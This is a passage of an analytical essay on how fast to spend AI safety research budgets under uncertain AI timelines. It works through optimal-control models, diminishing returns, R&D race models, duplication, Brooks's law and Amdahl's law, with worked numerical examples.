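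The original paper, however, compares the value of a little extra safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with its value for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. It doesn't schedule a budget. The ratio of the two values is the product of three ratios, which Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate in 2015. The median estimates were that early arrival is 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that present-day work is 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem as to the later one, and that the later problem will receive 10 times as much work in total. Together, these estimates make extra work on the early problem about 3.3 times as valuable.

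This is close to comparing p·Q′, the left side of the singular-arc condition, at two dates, but it omits the right side, which contains the interest rate. Cotton-Barratt's second model adds something like interest by assuming that work today attracts more work later, so that effort on each problem grows exponentially. The comparison then depends on the ratio of the work each problem has received so far. With a median estimate of 3 for that ratio, early-scenario work is worth only 0.22 × 3, or about two-thirds, as much as later-scenario work.

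Cotton-Barratt warns that the results of these models depend heavily on the logarithm. Replacing it with a square root in the first model turns the factor of 10 into √10, or about 3.2, and makes the two kinds of work almost equally valuable. The estimates also varied widely, and one person's figures could reverse the conclusion reached with another's.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note on strategy for advanced AI, accepts that early scenarios are more neglected but argues that this alone doesn't show they should take priority. If AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 instead of 2027, there is more time to build up money and people, which the note says have grown by 10 to 25 percent a year in the effective altruism community. It also estimates that avoiding an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 percent more in the 2035 scenario,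 mainly because the 2027 scenario carries a greater risk of extreme concentration of power. It concludes that researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on the earlier scenario, and funders on the later one.

### Where Dickens's 30 percent per decade comes from

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) describes the model whose recommended spending peaks at about 3 percent of capital a year. In this model, the amount of research needed for safe AGI follows a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance that enough has been spent therefore rises along an S-curve as spending accumulates, as in Cook and Corlouer's model. The date AGI arrives also follows a log-normal distribution.

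The planner decides once per decade, over two centuries, what share of the fund to spend. Near the median date, the model's recommended spending is about 30 percent per decade, and the figure of 3 percent a year is that amount divided by ten. The program Dickens gives in the comments subtracts each decade's spending before applying ten years of investment growth to what is left. The fund in effect spends each decade's money in a lump at the start, so the annual figure makes the schedule look smoother than it is.

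The best evidence about what makes spending gradual comes from the earlier draft, whose objective lacked the logarithm of leftover money. The recommended spending in that draft was also faster for shorter timelines, but it used a much larger share of the money each decade. With low investment returns and an early expected arrival, the plan was to spend a little per decade and then the entire remaining budget, usually in the decade of greatest risk or shortly before. With high returns or a late arrival, the plan always saved some money for later, the same general pattern as in the $62.5 million example. Interest and uncertain research needs can therefore produce some gradual spending even when leftover money has no value in the model. The logarithm explains the low spending rate in the final version, and it rules out spending 100 percent because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

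The valuation of leftover capital therefore matters, and it is the weakest part of the model. As Dickens states the assumptions, welfare is zero after extinction and equals the logarithm of the remaining capital after survival. The logarithm of one is also zero, so surviving with one unit of capital is as bad as extinction. The model's answer therefore depends on the unit chosen. If a $1 billion fund is measured in dollars, spending 30 percent of it lowers the welfare of surviving by 1.7 percent. The same spending lowers it by 5.2 percent when the fund is measured in millions of dollars, so the planner needs a larger improvement in safety to justify the spending.

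A commenter, William Kiely, objects that leftover money should hardly matter compared with the value of getting friendly AGI at all, and prefers the older version of the model. Dickens replies that the newer model isn't necessarily more accurate. Its purpose was to test whether shorter timelines still call for faster spending when money has other uses, and in the model, they do. If the median arrival is ten years away, the optimal spending rate is 5 percent a year for the first decade. If the median is 100 years away, it is zero for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year.

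The comments also apply the model to labour, with recruiting and training in place of investment. Suppose the field has 1 percent of the labour it needs, training yields 20 percent a year, and the median arrival date is 2050. The model then assigns everyone to building capacity until 2050, and after that assigns about 30 percent of each decade's labour to research. This fits the S-shaped example, in which a small fund does better to grow before it spends. Dickens cautions that the calculation treats labour as something that disappears once used, although a researcher can keep working for decades.

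A more recent model spreads spending for a different reason. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, assumes that a donor who knew when AI would arrive would give the same amount every year until then. If AI is equally likely to arrive in five or ten years, the donor spreads half the fund over five years, at 20 percent of that half a year, and the other half over ten years, at 10 percent. Total giving is then 15 percent of the original fund a year for five years and 5 percent a year for five more. With a full probability distribution whose median is seven years, giving starts at around 20 percent of the original fund a year and declines.

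Dickens assumes equal giving, on the grounds that early donations can compound while later ones benefit from better information. The model leaves out investment returns, and Dickens suggests in the comments that a 5 percent real return would change little. Another commenter thinks that funds betting on AI might return 50 to 100 percent a year, which Dickens doubts. This disagreement would decide the schedule in the exponential model. A seven-year median corresponds to a constant hazard of about 10 percent a year, so at a 5 percent return the donor should give everything now, and at 50 percent most donors should keep a large reserve.

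## How diminishing returns within a year spread the effort

Dickens assumed that a donor who knew the arrival date would give equal amounts every year. A parallelization penalty can produce the same schedule, because with a known date and no interest, an even split loses the least to crowding. With an uncertain date the split is uneven, but the penalty still gives the planner a reason to avoid doing all the work in a single burst. We can isolate the penalty's effect by assuming again that Q rises in proportion to R, and that returns diminish only within each year, with g(x) = x^η and η between 0 and 1.

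### The power-law schedule

The planner now maximizes

∫ S(t)·x(t)^η dt, subject to ∫ e^(−rt)·x(t) dt = B

The Hamiltonian is the same as in the linear case except for the power:

H = S(t)·x^η + λ(t)·(r·M − x)

H is no longer a straight line in x but a curve that climbs steeply at first and then bends over, so its highest point lies in the middle, where the slope is zero:

η·S(t)·x^(η−1) = λ₀·e^(−rt)

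The left side is what one more unit of effort adds at date t, times the probability that it is in time. The right side is the price of a dollar at that date. Multiplying both sides by e^(rt) turns S(t) into V(t), the value of a dollar saved until t, and solving for x gives

x(t) = (η·V(t)/λ₀)^(1/(1−η))

The budget determines λ₀, which scales the whole schedule up or down without changing its shape. Effort is therefore proportional to V(t)^(1/(1−η)), or in full

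x(t) ∝ (S(t)·e^(rt))^(1/(1−η))

The formula reproduces the 61/39 split in the two-year example, where η = ½ makes the exponent 2 and 0.8² = 0.64, which is about the ratio of 39 to 61. In Dickens's example, a donor who thought five and ten years equally likely gave a third as much per year in the second five years as in the first. A power law gives the same ratio if η is about 0.37.

The exponent 1/(1−η) determines how strongly the planner favours good years. Suppose a dollar is worth 10 percent more in one year than in another. The better year then gets 15 percent more effort if η = 0.3 and 21 percent more if η = 0.5. At η = 0.9 it gets about 2.6 times as much, and at η = 0.99 nearly 14,000 times as much.

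Every year gets some effort, however bad the year is. The slope of x^η grows without limit as x approaches zero, so moving a small enough amount of money into an idle year always adds more there than it takes away elsewhere.

By the same formula, effort grows at the rate (r − h(t))/(1−η), because V grows at the rate r − h(t). Effort rises while the hazard is below the interest rate, peaks when they are equal and falls afterwards. The linear planner spent everything at the moment of that peak, whereas a planner facing a penalty starts earlier and finishes later. A larger penalty makes the rise and fall gentler.

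Retirement planning has the same mathematics. *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality* (Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury, 2012) reviews Menahem Yaari's 1965 model, in which a retiree with a fixed sum, no heirs and an unknown date of death decides how fast to spend. The retiree gets no value from money left at death, just as the planner gets none from money left at the deadline.

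Huang and colleagues then let the mortality rate change unpredictably, so that the retiree can adjust spending as news arrives. If the value of spending is logarithmic, this makes no difference to the initial spending rate. If it is less sharply curved than a logarithm, as every x^η is, the retiree should spend more slowly at first, to keep more money available for adjusting to the news. In their numerical experiments, the effect was fairly small. A research fund that expects better forecasts of the deadline therefore has a reason to hold back at the start, but probably only a little.

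### The rising hazard again

In the earlier example the hazard was 0.02t and money earned 8 percent, which gave V(t) = e^(0.08t − 0.01t²) and a single burst at year 4. Raising V to the power 1/(1−η) and completing the square gives

x(t) ∝ e^(−(t−4)²/(100(1−η)))

This is a bell curve centred on year 4, with a standard deviation of √(50(1−η)) years. The planner can't spend before year 0, so the left side of the curve is cut off there. The table shows the rate of effort for a starting budget of 100. The last column shows spending in today's money.

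| η | Standard deviation of the bell (years) | Effort at year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 12 | Share of budget spent in years 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 13.5 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 5.7 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 15.5 | 11.2 | 4.3 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 17.1 | 25.6 | 5.2 | 0.04 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.7 | under 0.001 | 1.4 | 77.6 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 84% |

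As η approaches 1, the bell narrows to a spike at year 4, so the corner solution is the limit of the interior ones. Most of the change happens close to 1, and the schedules for η = 0.3 and 0.5 are hard to tell apart. Even at 0.9, the planner works at a fifth of the peak rate on the first day, so a fairly small penalty is enough to rule out waiting idly for four years.

At the other extreme, as η approaches zero, effort becomes proportional to V, and the standard deviation reaches its maximum of about 7.1 years. The schedule still isn't flat, so the penalty alone doesn't justify equal effort every year unless the hazard equals the interest rate throughout.

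At 10 percent interest, the peak moves to year 5, just as the burst did. But the planner's effort at year 0 changes little. With η = 0.5, it falls from 11.2 to 10.2.

Diminishing returns also remove the linear planner's jump from 2039 to 2100 in the expert-survey example. With η = 0.5, raising the interest rate from 2.2 to 2.3 percent only lifts effort in 2100 from 92 to 103 percent of the 2039 level.

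### When the hazard is constant

With a power law and a constant hazard, effort grows or shrinks at the steady rate (r − h)/(1−η). If the planner spends a fixed share k of the fund each year, the fund grows at the rate r − k, and so does spending. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

k = (h − η·r)/(1−η)

When the hazard is 8 percent, raising the interest rate from 7.9 to 8.1 percent switches a planner with linear returns from spending everything today to waiting forever. With η = 0.5, the same increase only lowers spending from 8.1 to 7.9 percent of the fund per year.

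The next table gives the share for a fund that earns 5 percent. The two lowest hazards are the extremes implied by the expert survey. A hazard of 10 percent corresponds to a median of about seven years, and 37 percent is the low end of what Lifland and colleagues' forecast implies. Each row uses a constant hazard, although none of these forecasters claims that the hazard is constant.

| Hazard | η = 0.3 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.9 |
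|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 0.3% a year | no best schedule | no best schedule |
| 2.7% | 1.7% a year | 0.4% a year | no best schedule |
| 10% | 12% a year | 15% a year | 55% a year |
| 37% | 51% a year | 69% a year | 325% a year |

At a hazard of 37 percent, a parallelization penalty can justify gradual spending, whereas a concave success function could not justify any. The fund falls to half its starting size in about 13 months with η = 0.5 and in under three months with η = 0.9.

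The upper right of the table shows that the penalty doesn't always fix the linear model's problem with patience. If h is below η·r, the formula gives a share of zero or less, and delaying any schedule further improves it. In Trammell's example, with 7 percent returns and a 1 percent hazard, a best schedule exists only if η is below one-seventh. For a very patient fund, the date depends more on a limit to how much knowledge is worth having than on crowding.

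An interior schedule can also lean heavily towards early work. In Gan's model of an AI company, when computing power for safety research is taken from customers, the best ratio of safety computing to customer computing falls over time under the baseline assumptions. The ratio falls partly because early knowledge protects for longer, as with early pauses, and partly because computing power becomes more valuable to customers as the models improve. In a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, this front-loaded safety work lowers the chance to 51 percent.

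Gan also applies a square root to capability research, the work that makes the models stronger. Halving its share of computing power slows progress by only 29 percent, so a company can move computing power elsewhere with less delay than linear returns would imply.

### Returns that allow idle years

The power law implies that the first dollar spent in a year is unlimitedly productive, but diminishing returns in general do not. This implication is also hard to believe, since a part-time researcher who is the only person working that year would probably not achieve many times more per hour than a member of a small team.

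An alternative with a finite slope at zero is

g(x) = 400·ln(1 + x/400)

The first unit of effort adds 1, and later units add gradually less. Since the first unit in an idle year is now worth only V(t), the planner leaves the year idle whenever V(t) is below λ₀. In other years effort is 400·(V(t)/λ₀ − 1).

With the same rising hazard, 8 percent interest and a budget of 100, work begins a little after year 1, climbs to about 35 units a year at year 4 and stops a little before year 7. The penalty is mild, since one more unit at the peak still adds 92 percent as much as the first. With a budget of 267 or more, work would start immediately and continue until at least year 8. Under the power law, extra money raises effort by the same proportion in every year, but with this function it also pays for work in years that would get none under a smaller budget.

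A fund can therefore face diminishing returns in every year and still be right to wait. The decision depends on how productive the first few researchers are, and a curve fitted only to large fields may provide little evidence about that.

### Firms working towards a prize

Economists have used concave within-period returns in models of research and development since at least the early 1970s. Lucas (1971), in *Optimal Management of a Research and Development Project*, analysed four versions of a single project that pays only on completion, with the completion time either known or random and yearly costs either fixed or variable. In the variable-cost versions, the firm can finish sooner by spending more.

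Grossman and Shapiro extend the case in which a firm knows how much progress it needs. They find that effort should rise steadily, assuming the firm has no rivals or outside deadline and the prize is worth the same whenever it arrives. Along the best plan, the marginal product of spending, g′(x), falls at the interest rate. A dollar spent next year costs less in today's money than a dollar spent now, so it is worth spending even if it buys correspondingly less progress. Lucas had already noticed this pattern, which Grossman and Shapiro liken to Hotelling's rule, the result in resource economics that the price of an exhaustible resource, net of extraction costs, rises at the interest rate.

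For a power law, spending therefore grows at the rate r/(1−η), which is the growth rate found above with the hazard set to zero. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the project needs 10 units of progress, money earns 8 percent a year and g(x) = √x. The firm should increase its spending until the benefit of finishing a moment sooner equals the extra cost. In this case, that happens at a spending rate of 8, the yearly interest on the prize. Since spending grows at 16 percent a year, the firm starts at a rate of 4.1 and finishes after 4.2 years. If the project needed 20 units of progress, the firm would start at 1.5, take 10.4 years and again end at 8.

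If the interest rate is zero, the firm spends at a constant rate, because it has no reason to prefer later costs and spending unevenly would make the busy periods less productive. If there is also no deadline or start-up cost, that constant rate shrinks towards zero, because going more slowly always saves money.

Real projects are rarely so predictable. *Risky R & D with Rivalry* (Kamien and Schwartz, 1974) considers a firm that doesn't know how much effort its project needs or when a rival might finish first. Effort accumulates through a concave g with a finite slope at zero. The firm gets the whole reward if it finishes first and nothing otherwise, and the reward doesn't depend on the date. The completion rate, which is the probability that the next bit of effort finishes the project if earlier effort hasn't, never falls as effort accumulates. The chance per year that a rival succeeds never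 falls either.

Under these assumptions, planned spending on any project worth starting rises until someone succeeds or the planning period ends. No idle periods occur, although the finite slope would permit them. Kamien and Schwartz note that the result depends on the completion rate. If researchers become more pessimistic after failing for a long time, spending may stop rising.

This result differs from the bell curve, where a growing hazard eventually makes effort fall, because unspent money is treated differently. A firm whose rival wins stops spending and keeps the rest, so the threat of a rival makes both planned future costs and future rewards less likely. The planner of a safety fund loses the use of whatever is left at the deadline. Under that assumption, the hazard only favors earlier work. If leftover money has other good uses, the fund's position is closer to the firm's, and the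 case for an early peak is weaker.

Kamien and Schwartz also compare two firms that are identical except that only one expects rivals. If their spending paths cross, the firm with rivals spends less early in the project and more later. They could not establish whether the paths cross. A firm may also decide not to start because it expects a rival, but a firm that has started doesn't quit before someone succeeds.

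Growing pessimism matters when nobody knows how difficult the research is. Grossman and Shapiro consider a firm without rivals. If the completion rate rises or stays level up to a known maximum difficulty, spending rises. If the rate is constant and there is no maximum, spending is constant too, since each failure leaves the firm where it was. If the rate falls for long enough, the firm cuts its spending and may abandon the project. They also consider a prize that can come only at the end of either of two experiments. Effort rises during the first experiment, drops suddenly if it fails, and then rises again.

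In these cases, effort generally follows the current value of the project. Mehrez (1983), in *Development and marketing strategies for a class of R and D projects*, quotes related results from Aldrich and Morton, who removed the fixed end date from Kamien and Schwartz's earlier work. Spending rises and falls with the success rate but peaks earlier, because a firm that expects its prospects to worsen already values the project less. When the success rate is falling, a firm that has stopped a project should not resume it.

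Lichtenberg (1988), in *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment*, tested Grossman and Shapiro's predictions on projects that US defence contractors had reported to the Defense Department. For each continuing project, Lichtenberg divided the staff time planned for the next year by the average yearly staff time so far. With extreme values removed, the mean ratio was 1.30, which fits the prediction that effort rises. But contractors tended to plan about 14 percent more staff time than they later used, which accounts for roughly half of the apparent increase.

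The remainder is about the size the theory could produce, since a square-root g and 8 percent interest imply growth of 17 percent over a year, but gradual hiring would produce the same pattern. The theory also suggests a flatter path for projects of more uncertain difficulty, and Lichtenberg found no sign of that. Basic research had the same mean ratio as development, 1.30, although its completion dates were harder to predict. The typical completed project used only about one and a half person-years, so the data offer little guidance on how a whole field should schedule its work.

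### Start-up costs and bursts

The first units of effort in a year often achieve nothing, although we have assumed so far that they are the most productive. A laboratory has to pay for its building and equipment before anyone runs an experiment, and a team that is too small may spend all its time on administration. Grossman and Shapiro allow for this by including a start-up cost at every moment, so that progress, g(x), is zero when spending, x, is below that cost. With no interest, the best rate of effort then maximizes progress per dollar, g(x)/x. With a positive interest rate, the firm always works faster than that.

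Suppose the first 10 units of effort in any year go to overheads, so that x units produce progress g(x) = √(x − 10) above 10 and zero below. Progress per unit is highest at x = 20. A planner has a budget of 100 units and ten years, with no interest and no risk of an early deadline. These are some of the planner's options.

| Effort in each active year | Active years | Total progress |
|---|---|---|
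| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12.5 | 8 | 12.6 |
| **20** | **5** | **15.8** |
| 25 | 4 | 15.5 |
| 50 | 2 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 9.5 |

Spreading the budget evenly over the decade produces no progress. Putting it all into one year is better, but crowding wastes much of the gain. The best plan is to work at 20 a year for five years and stay idle for the other five. Once the budget reaches 200, the planner can work at this efficient rate every year and should leave no year idle. With a budget of 300, the planner should work at 30 a year throughout, for total progress of 44.7.

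Marketing researchers studied the same geometry because advertisers face a similar choice between a steady campaign and bursts. Feinberg (1992), in *Pulsing Policies for Aggregate Advertising Models*, describes an S-shaped response curve, in which small amounts of advertising have little effect. A straight line from the origin is tangent to this curve at one level of spending. If the best average spending is below that level, the advertiser should alternate between zero and that level. *Optimal advertising strategies* (1989) explains that rapid switching, in theory, replaces the true response with a straight line above it. If the best average is above the tangent level, or if the curve is concave everywhere, spending should be steady.

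Start-up costs bring back corner solutions because they make returns linear in the average rate of effort below the efficient rate. In that range, a slightly larger budget allows slightly more active time at the same productivity. A planner who faces a hazard or earns interest therefore uses the best dates first, as in the linear model.

In the rising-hazard example, with 8 percent interest, a budget of 100 and the same overheads, the planner does nothing for about ten months and then jumps to 20 units a year. Effort climbs to 22 at year 4, falls back to 20 a little after year 7 and then drops to zero. Crowding keeps the planner from concentrating the work at year 4, and the overheads keep it from spreading small amounts of work over decades.

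In Feinberg's simplest cases, the best policy is to switch advertising on and off infinitely fast, which no advertiser can do. *Advertising Cost Interactions and the Optimality of Pulsing* proves that bursts of finite length can be best when there is a cost to switching as well as a fixed cost of being active. Switching is particularly damaging in research, because a laboratory that closes for a year loses its staff and much of what they know. A small research budget is therefore probably best spent on one continuous block of work.

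Evidence on the minimum useful scale of research comes mostly from university groups. Kenna and Berche (2011) distinguish two critical masses. A group below the lower one is vulnerable, and above the upper one, which is twice as large, adding members improves quality more slowly. Their analysis of British and French research evaluations, reported in Europhysics News' *The relationship between quality and quantity in research* (2010), put the lower value at about 2 people in pure mathematics, 6 in applied mathematics, 10 in biology and 13 in physics.

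These numbers are much less strict thresholds than the start-up cost in the example. Kenna and Berche found no threshold size at which quality begins to improve, and a physics group of eight still produces research. Quality may also cause departments to grow. But the large differences between fields suggest that theoretical safety work, which resembles mathematics, could run steadily on a small budget, while work that needs a large experimental team might have to wait until it can be adequately staffed.

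The minimum scale of a team also differs from that of a field. If 20 units a year pay for one team at its most efficient size, 200 units pay for ten such teams. If the teams were independent, they would make ten times the progress of one, and returns for the field would be linear up to any size. A planner with plenty of money would again choose the single burst, even though each team has sharply diminishing returns. The power law can describe a whole field only if teams reduce one another's output, for instance by pursuing the same idea or competing for the same few experienced researchers.

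## Why many researchers working at once get less done per person

Two teams that pursue the same idea may produce only one result between them. Output per person can also fall because people spend time coordinating, some steps have to wait for others, or the field is short of something researchers need, such as computing power. These causes imply different curves for g(x), the knowledge gained in a year from effort x, and some give a planner no reason to spread the work over more years.

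### Duplication

Suppose a problem has n equally promising approaches, and each of N researchers picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked. The chance that one researcher misses a particular approach is 1 − 1/n, and the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − 1/n)^N. The expected number of approaches that at least one person tries is therefore

n·(1 − (1 − 1/n)^N)

If 50 researchers each choose one of 50 approaches independently at random, they will try about 32 different approaches on average. The other 18 or so researchers repeat someone else's work, and about 18 approaches go untried. A 51st researcher choosing the same way would have only a 36 percent chance of trying something new.

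Now suppose ten researchers work each year for five years, and each group knows what earlier groups have tried. The first ten cover 9.1 approaches on average. The next ten choose among the remaining 41 or so and cover another 9.0. The last three groups add 8.7, 8.3 and 7.5, for a total of between 42 and 43.

| Schedule | How researchers choose | Approaches covered |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in one year | At random | 31.8 |
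| 10 a year for five years | At random, unaware of earlier work | 31.8 |
| 25 a year for two years | At random among untried approaches | 37.0 |
| **10 a year for five years** | **At random among untried approaches** | **42.5** |
| 50 in one year | A coordinator assigns them | 50 |

Going slowly helps only because researchers can learn the results of earlier years. If nobody learns what earlier groups did, 50 blind choices cover the same number of approaches whether people make them in one year or in five. A coordinator who gives each researcher a different approach also removes the gain, because 50 people can then cover all the approaches at once. Duplication therefore favours a slower schedule when researchers learn about finished work but not about work in progress.

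Gabrovski (2018) argues in *Coordination Frictions and Economic Growth* that firms rarely coordinate their research because there are too many projects to track and competitors keep theirs secret. Alexander Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed for patents on the telephone within hours of each other. Earlier publication seems to reduce duplication. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* reports that duplication fell in both the American and European patent systems after a US law made it the default to publish applications 18 months after filing.

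Going slowly is still risky, because the deadline may arrive before the five-year schedule overtakes the single burst at the end of year four. If the deadline has a 15 percent chance of arriving in each year after the first, each schedule covers an average of about 32 approaches in time. Splitting the researchers 25/25 over two years covers about 34. As with the square-root returns in the earlier two-year example, the planner does best by spreading the work a little.

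When n is large, the formula is close to n·(1 − e^(−N/n)), the curve Gabrovski uses for a whole economy. A planner who could assign firms to projects would put exactly one firm on each idea. In Gabrovski's calibrated model, a planner who could choose only the number of firms would accept that 52 percent of innovations are duplicates, because fewer firms would leave more ideas untried. A high duplication rate therefore doesn't show that a field has too many people.

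Assuming that researchers choose at random may also be too optimistic. As *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out, many of the strategies for attacking a scientific problem are public knowledge, so researchers may crowd into the ones that look best. If half of the 50 researchers' choices fall on ten fashionable approaches, the group covers about 28 approaches instead of 32.

Yet a lack of coordination can waste most of the effort without creating diminishing returns. Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh (2015), in *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination*, consider an endless row of boxes, one of which holds a prize. With assigned boxes, k searchers find it k times as fast as one searcher. If they can't communicate, the best possible speed-up is

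(k/4)·(1 + 1/k)²

Two searchers are then only 1.125 times as fast as one. But 100 searchers are 25.5 times as fast and 200 are 50.5 times as fast, so doubling a large group almost doubles its speed. Larger groups can spread their random choices over a longer stretch of the row, which is impossible when there are only 50 approaches. Each searcher in a large group achieves about a quarter of what a coordinated one would, but a planner gains almost nothing by spreading the group's search over time.

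### Coordination and Brooks's law

Avoiding duplication also takes time, because researchers have to talk to each other. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 1,225 for 50. Fred Brooks used this count in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book about managing software projects, to argue that people and months aren't interchangeable. When every part of a task affects every other part, the extra communication can outweigh the benefit of dividing the work.

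Suppose each person spends 2 percent of their time keeping up with each colleague. The group then does the work of

N·(1 − 0.02·(N − 1))

people who never need to talk. Ten people do the work of 8.2 and 25 do the work of 13, but 50 do the work of only one because they spend 98 percent of their time communicating. Unlike a power law, this curve eventually turns down. A planner should never employ more than about 25 people at once on such a project, however close the deadline is, so the peak acts as a cap on effort.

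Most fields don't need everyone to talk to everyone else. If the 50 people form ten independent teams of five, they do the work of 46. If one person from each team also keeps up with the other nine teams, they still do the work of about 44. Brooks recommends a similar arrangement, proposed by Harlan Mills, in which a small team handles each part of a large job and one person on the team does most of the design. Communication therefore limits a single tightly connected project much more than it limits a field.

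Brooks's best-known example concerns a project that is already late. Three programmers have four months for a task that their manager estimates at 12 person-months, but the first quarter takes them two months instead of one. If only that quarter was underestimated, nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two programmers. One of the original three spends a month training them while the other two do two person-months of work. More than seven person-months then remain, because the task has to be divided again and tested for longer. The five programmers can't finish that in one month, and the product is as late as it would have been without the newcomers.

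Brooks summed this up as "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which he admitted was an outrageous oversimplification. Much of the loss in the example comes from adding people partway through. A team of five from the start would have had more pairs of people to keep informed, but nobody would have spent a month training new colleagues.

### Steps that have to follow one another

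Some work can't go faster however many people join. Brooks's example is pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women a manager assigns to it. When only part of a project is like this, the standard formula is Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of the work is serial and the remaining fraction p can be divided among N workers, the project goes faster by a factor of

1/(s + p/N)

If a tenth of the work is serial, ten workers are 5.3 times as fast as one, and 100 are 9.2 times as fast. No number of workers can be more than ten times as fast, because the serial tenth takes the same time however many there are.

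Amdahl (1967) made the original argument about computers, without equations. He observed that about 40 percent of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, and that this work appeared to be sequential. In specialized settings this share might be halved, but probably not cut to a third. Amdahl concluded that parallel processing could raise speed by at most five to seven times.

Two decades later, Gustafson (1988) reported in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* speed-ups of more than 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial fractions in the three programs were 0.4 to 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of only about 110 to 200. Gustafson's team exceeded these figures by increasing the size of the problem along with the number of processors. The serial part hardly grew, so it became a smaller share of the total work. Gustafson argued that people with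 more computing power usually run a more detailed simulation instead of finishing the old one sooner.

A larger research field therefore runs into Amdahl's ceiling if it needs one particular method to be ready before the deadline, and extra researchers soon stop helping. If there are many useful problems to work on, the extra researchers can take up others while one problem is stuck on a serial step.

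Serial steps don't have to reduce output per researcher. Suppose a project would take one person 100 months, ten of them serial. Ten people can do it in 19 months: ten for the serial part and nine for the rest. If all ten stay on the project throughout, it uses 190 person-months. If nine of them do other useful work during the serial part, it still takes only 100. The project will last at least ten months however many people work on it, which is a reason to start early, as in Ord's point about serial depth. But planners can still use a large burst of effort on the parts that people can do in parallel.

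### Scarce complements

Researchers also need things that their own labour can't quickly replace. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) models new knowledge as the output of computing resources K and people L, using a formula that economists call a Cobb–Douglas production function:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where A is a measure of productivity and α is between zero and one. If the amount of computing power is fixed for the year, output rises as L^(1−α). This is exactly the power law from the previous section, with η = 1 − α. With α = ½, a field needs four times as many researchers to produce twice as much.

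But the exponents on K and L add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles output. A planner who can buy more computing power and hire more people at constant prices therefore faces no parallelization penalty per dollar spent. The penalty appears only when the supply of some input can't increase within the year. Experienced supervisors are probably a better example of such an input than computing power, because experience takes years to gain.

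Cobb–Douglas also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that enough researchers can always make up for a shortage of the other input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that computing power for experiments could strongly complement research labour and hold back AI progress. In an extreme case, each of a field's ten supervisors can guide five junior researchers, and a junior without a supervisor produces nothing. Output then rises in a straight line up to 50 juniors, then stays flat. This is the capped linear model again, and the best schedule is bang-bang.

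### One exponent for several causes

The next table compares total output under the four causes, using the numbers from the examples above and α = ½. The last two columns show the power λ at which N^λ gives the same increase when a field doubles in size.

| Cause | 10 researchers | 50 researchers | 100 researchers | λ from 10 to 20 | λ from 50 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication among 50 approaches | 9.1 | 31.8 | 43.4 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
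| 2% of time spent on each colleague | 8.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | none |
| One tenth of the work serial | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Fixed computing power, α = ½ | 3.2 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the fixed complement gives the same exponent at both sizes. An exponent that fits a field of 20 people may be far too optimistic for the same field with 100. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly raises the possibility that a rapidly growing population of AI researchers could do the most parallelizable tasks first, so each further increase in numbers would help less. One alternative it considers replaces the power law with a logarithm, under which every doubling of the workforce adds the same amount to the rate of progress.

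Economists nonetheless usually use a single exponent, in what they call an idea production function. In the notation used so far, with L researchers and a constant θ, it is

R′ = θ·L^λ·R^φ

*Introduction to Economic Growth*, by Jones and Vollrath, takes this form from Jones's 1995 paper, *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. The exponent λ, which lies between zero and one, represents the "stepping on toes" effect and plays the same role as the returns exponent η. The other exponent, φ, describes how past knowledge affects new research. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, as calculus and the laser did, and negative if finding the easy ideas first makes later ones harder. It is zero if the two effects cancel.

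The two exponents have very different effects on a schedule. As long as φ is below one, which Jones and Vollrath assume, we can measure knowledge on a new scale, Z = R^(1−φ)/(1−φ). Progress on that scale is simply

Z′ = θ·L^λ

so φ has disappeared from the equation for progress. It now affects only how much a given Z raises the chance of success, which is the job of the success function Q. If λ = 1 and φ = −1, for instance, the stock is proportional to the square root of all the effort so far. That is the case from the two-year example in which the best split stayed at 100/0.

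The effects can interact. In the duplication example, ten researchers covered 9.1 approaches in the first year but 7.5 in the fifth, because a shorter list of untried approaches makes collisions more likely. If each approach tried had opened up one new approach, the list would have stayed at 50 and the five groups would have covered nearly 46 in total. Gabrovski (2022) makes this link explicit in *Coordination frictions and economic growth*, where the ratio of firms to available projects determines the strength of both effects.

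Individual researchers may not notice a low λ. Jones and Vollrath compare it to a busy highway, where each driver slows the others only slightly and ignores the effect. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, distinguish accidental duplication, such as two researchers finding the same improvement to inkjet printing, from deliberate duplication, such as firms racing to patent a faster computer chip.

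The same problem affects small donors. With λ = ½, one more researcher adds only half the average progress per researcher, because the newcomer's work reduces what everyone else adds. A small donor should still give in a single year, but the best year may be one when few others are working, even if a dollar would otherwise be worth slightly less then.

### The cost of growing quickly

A field may also work gradually because it can't hire and train people fast enough. This adjustment cost depends on how quickly effort changes, x′(t), while the parallelization penalty depends on the level of effort, x(t). A stable group of 100 researchers might have a large penalty every year and no adjustment cost. A group that has just grown from 20 to 40 might be losing months to training, even though 40 people who already knew the work would hardly slow each other down.

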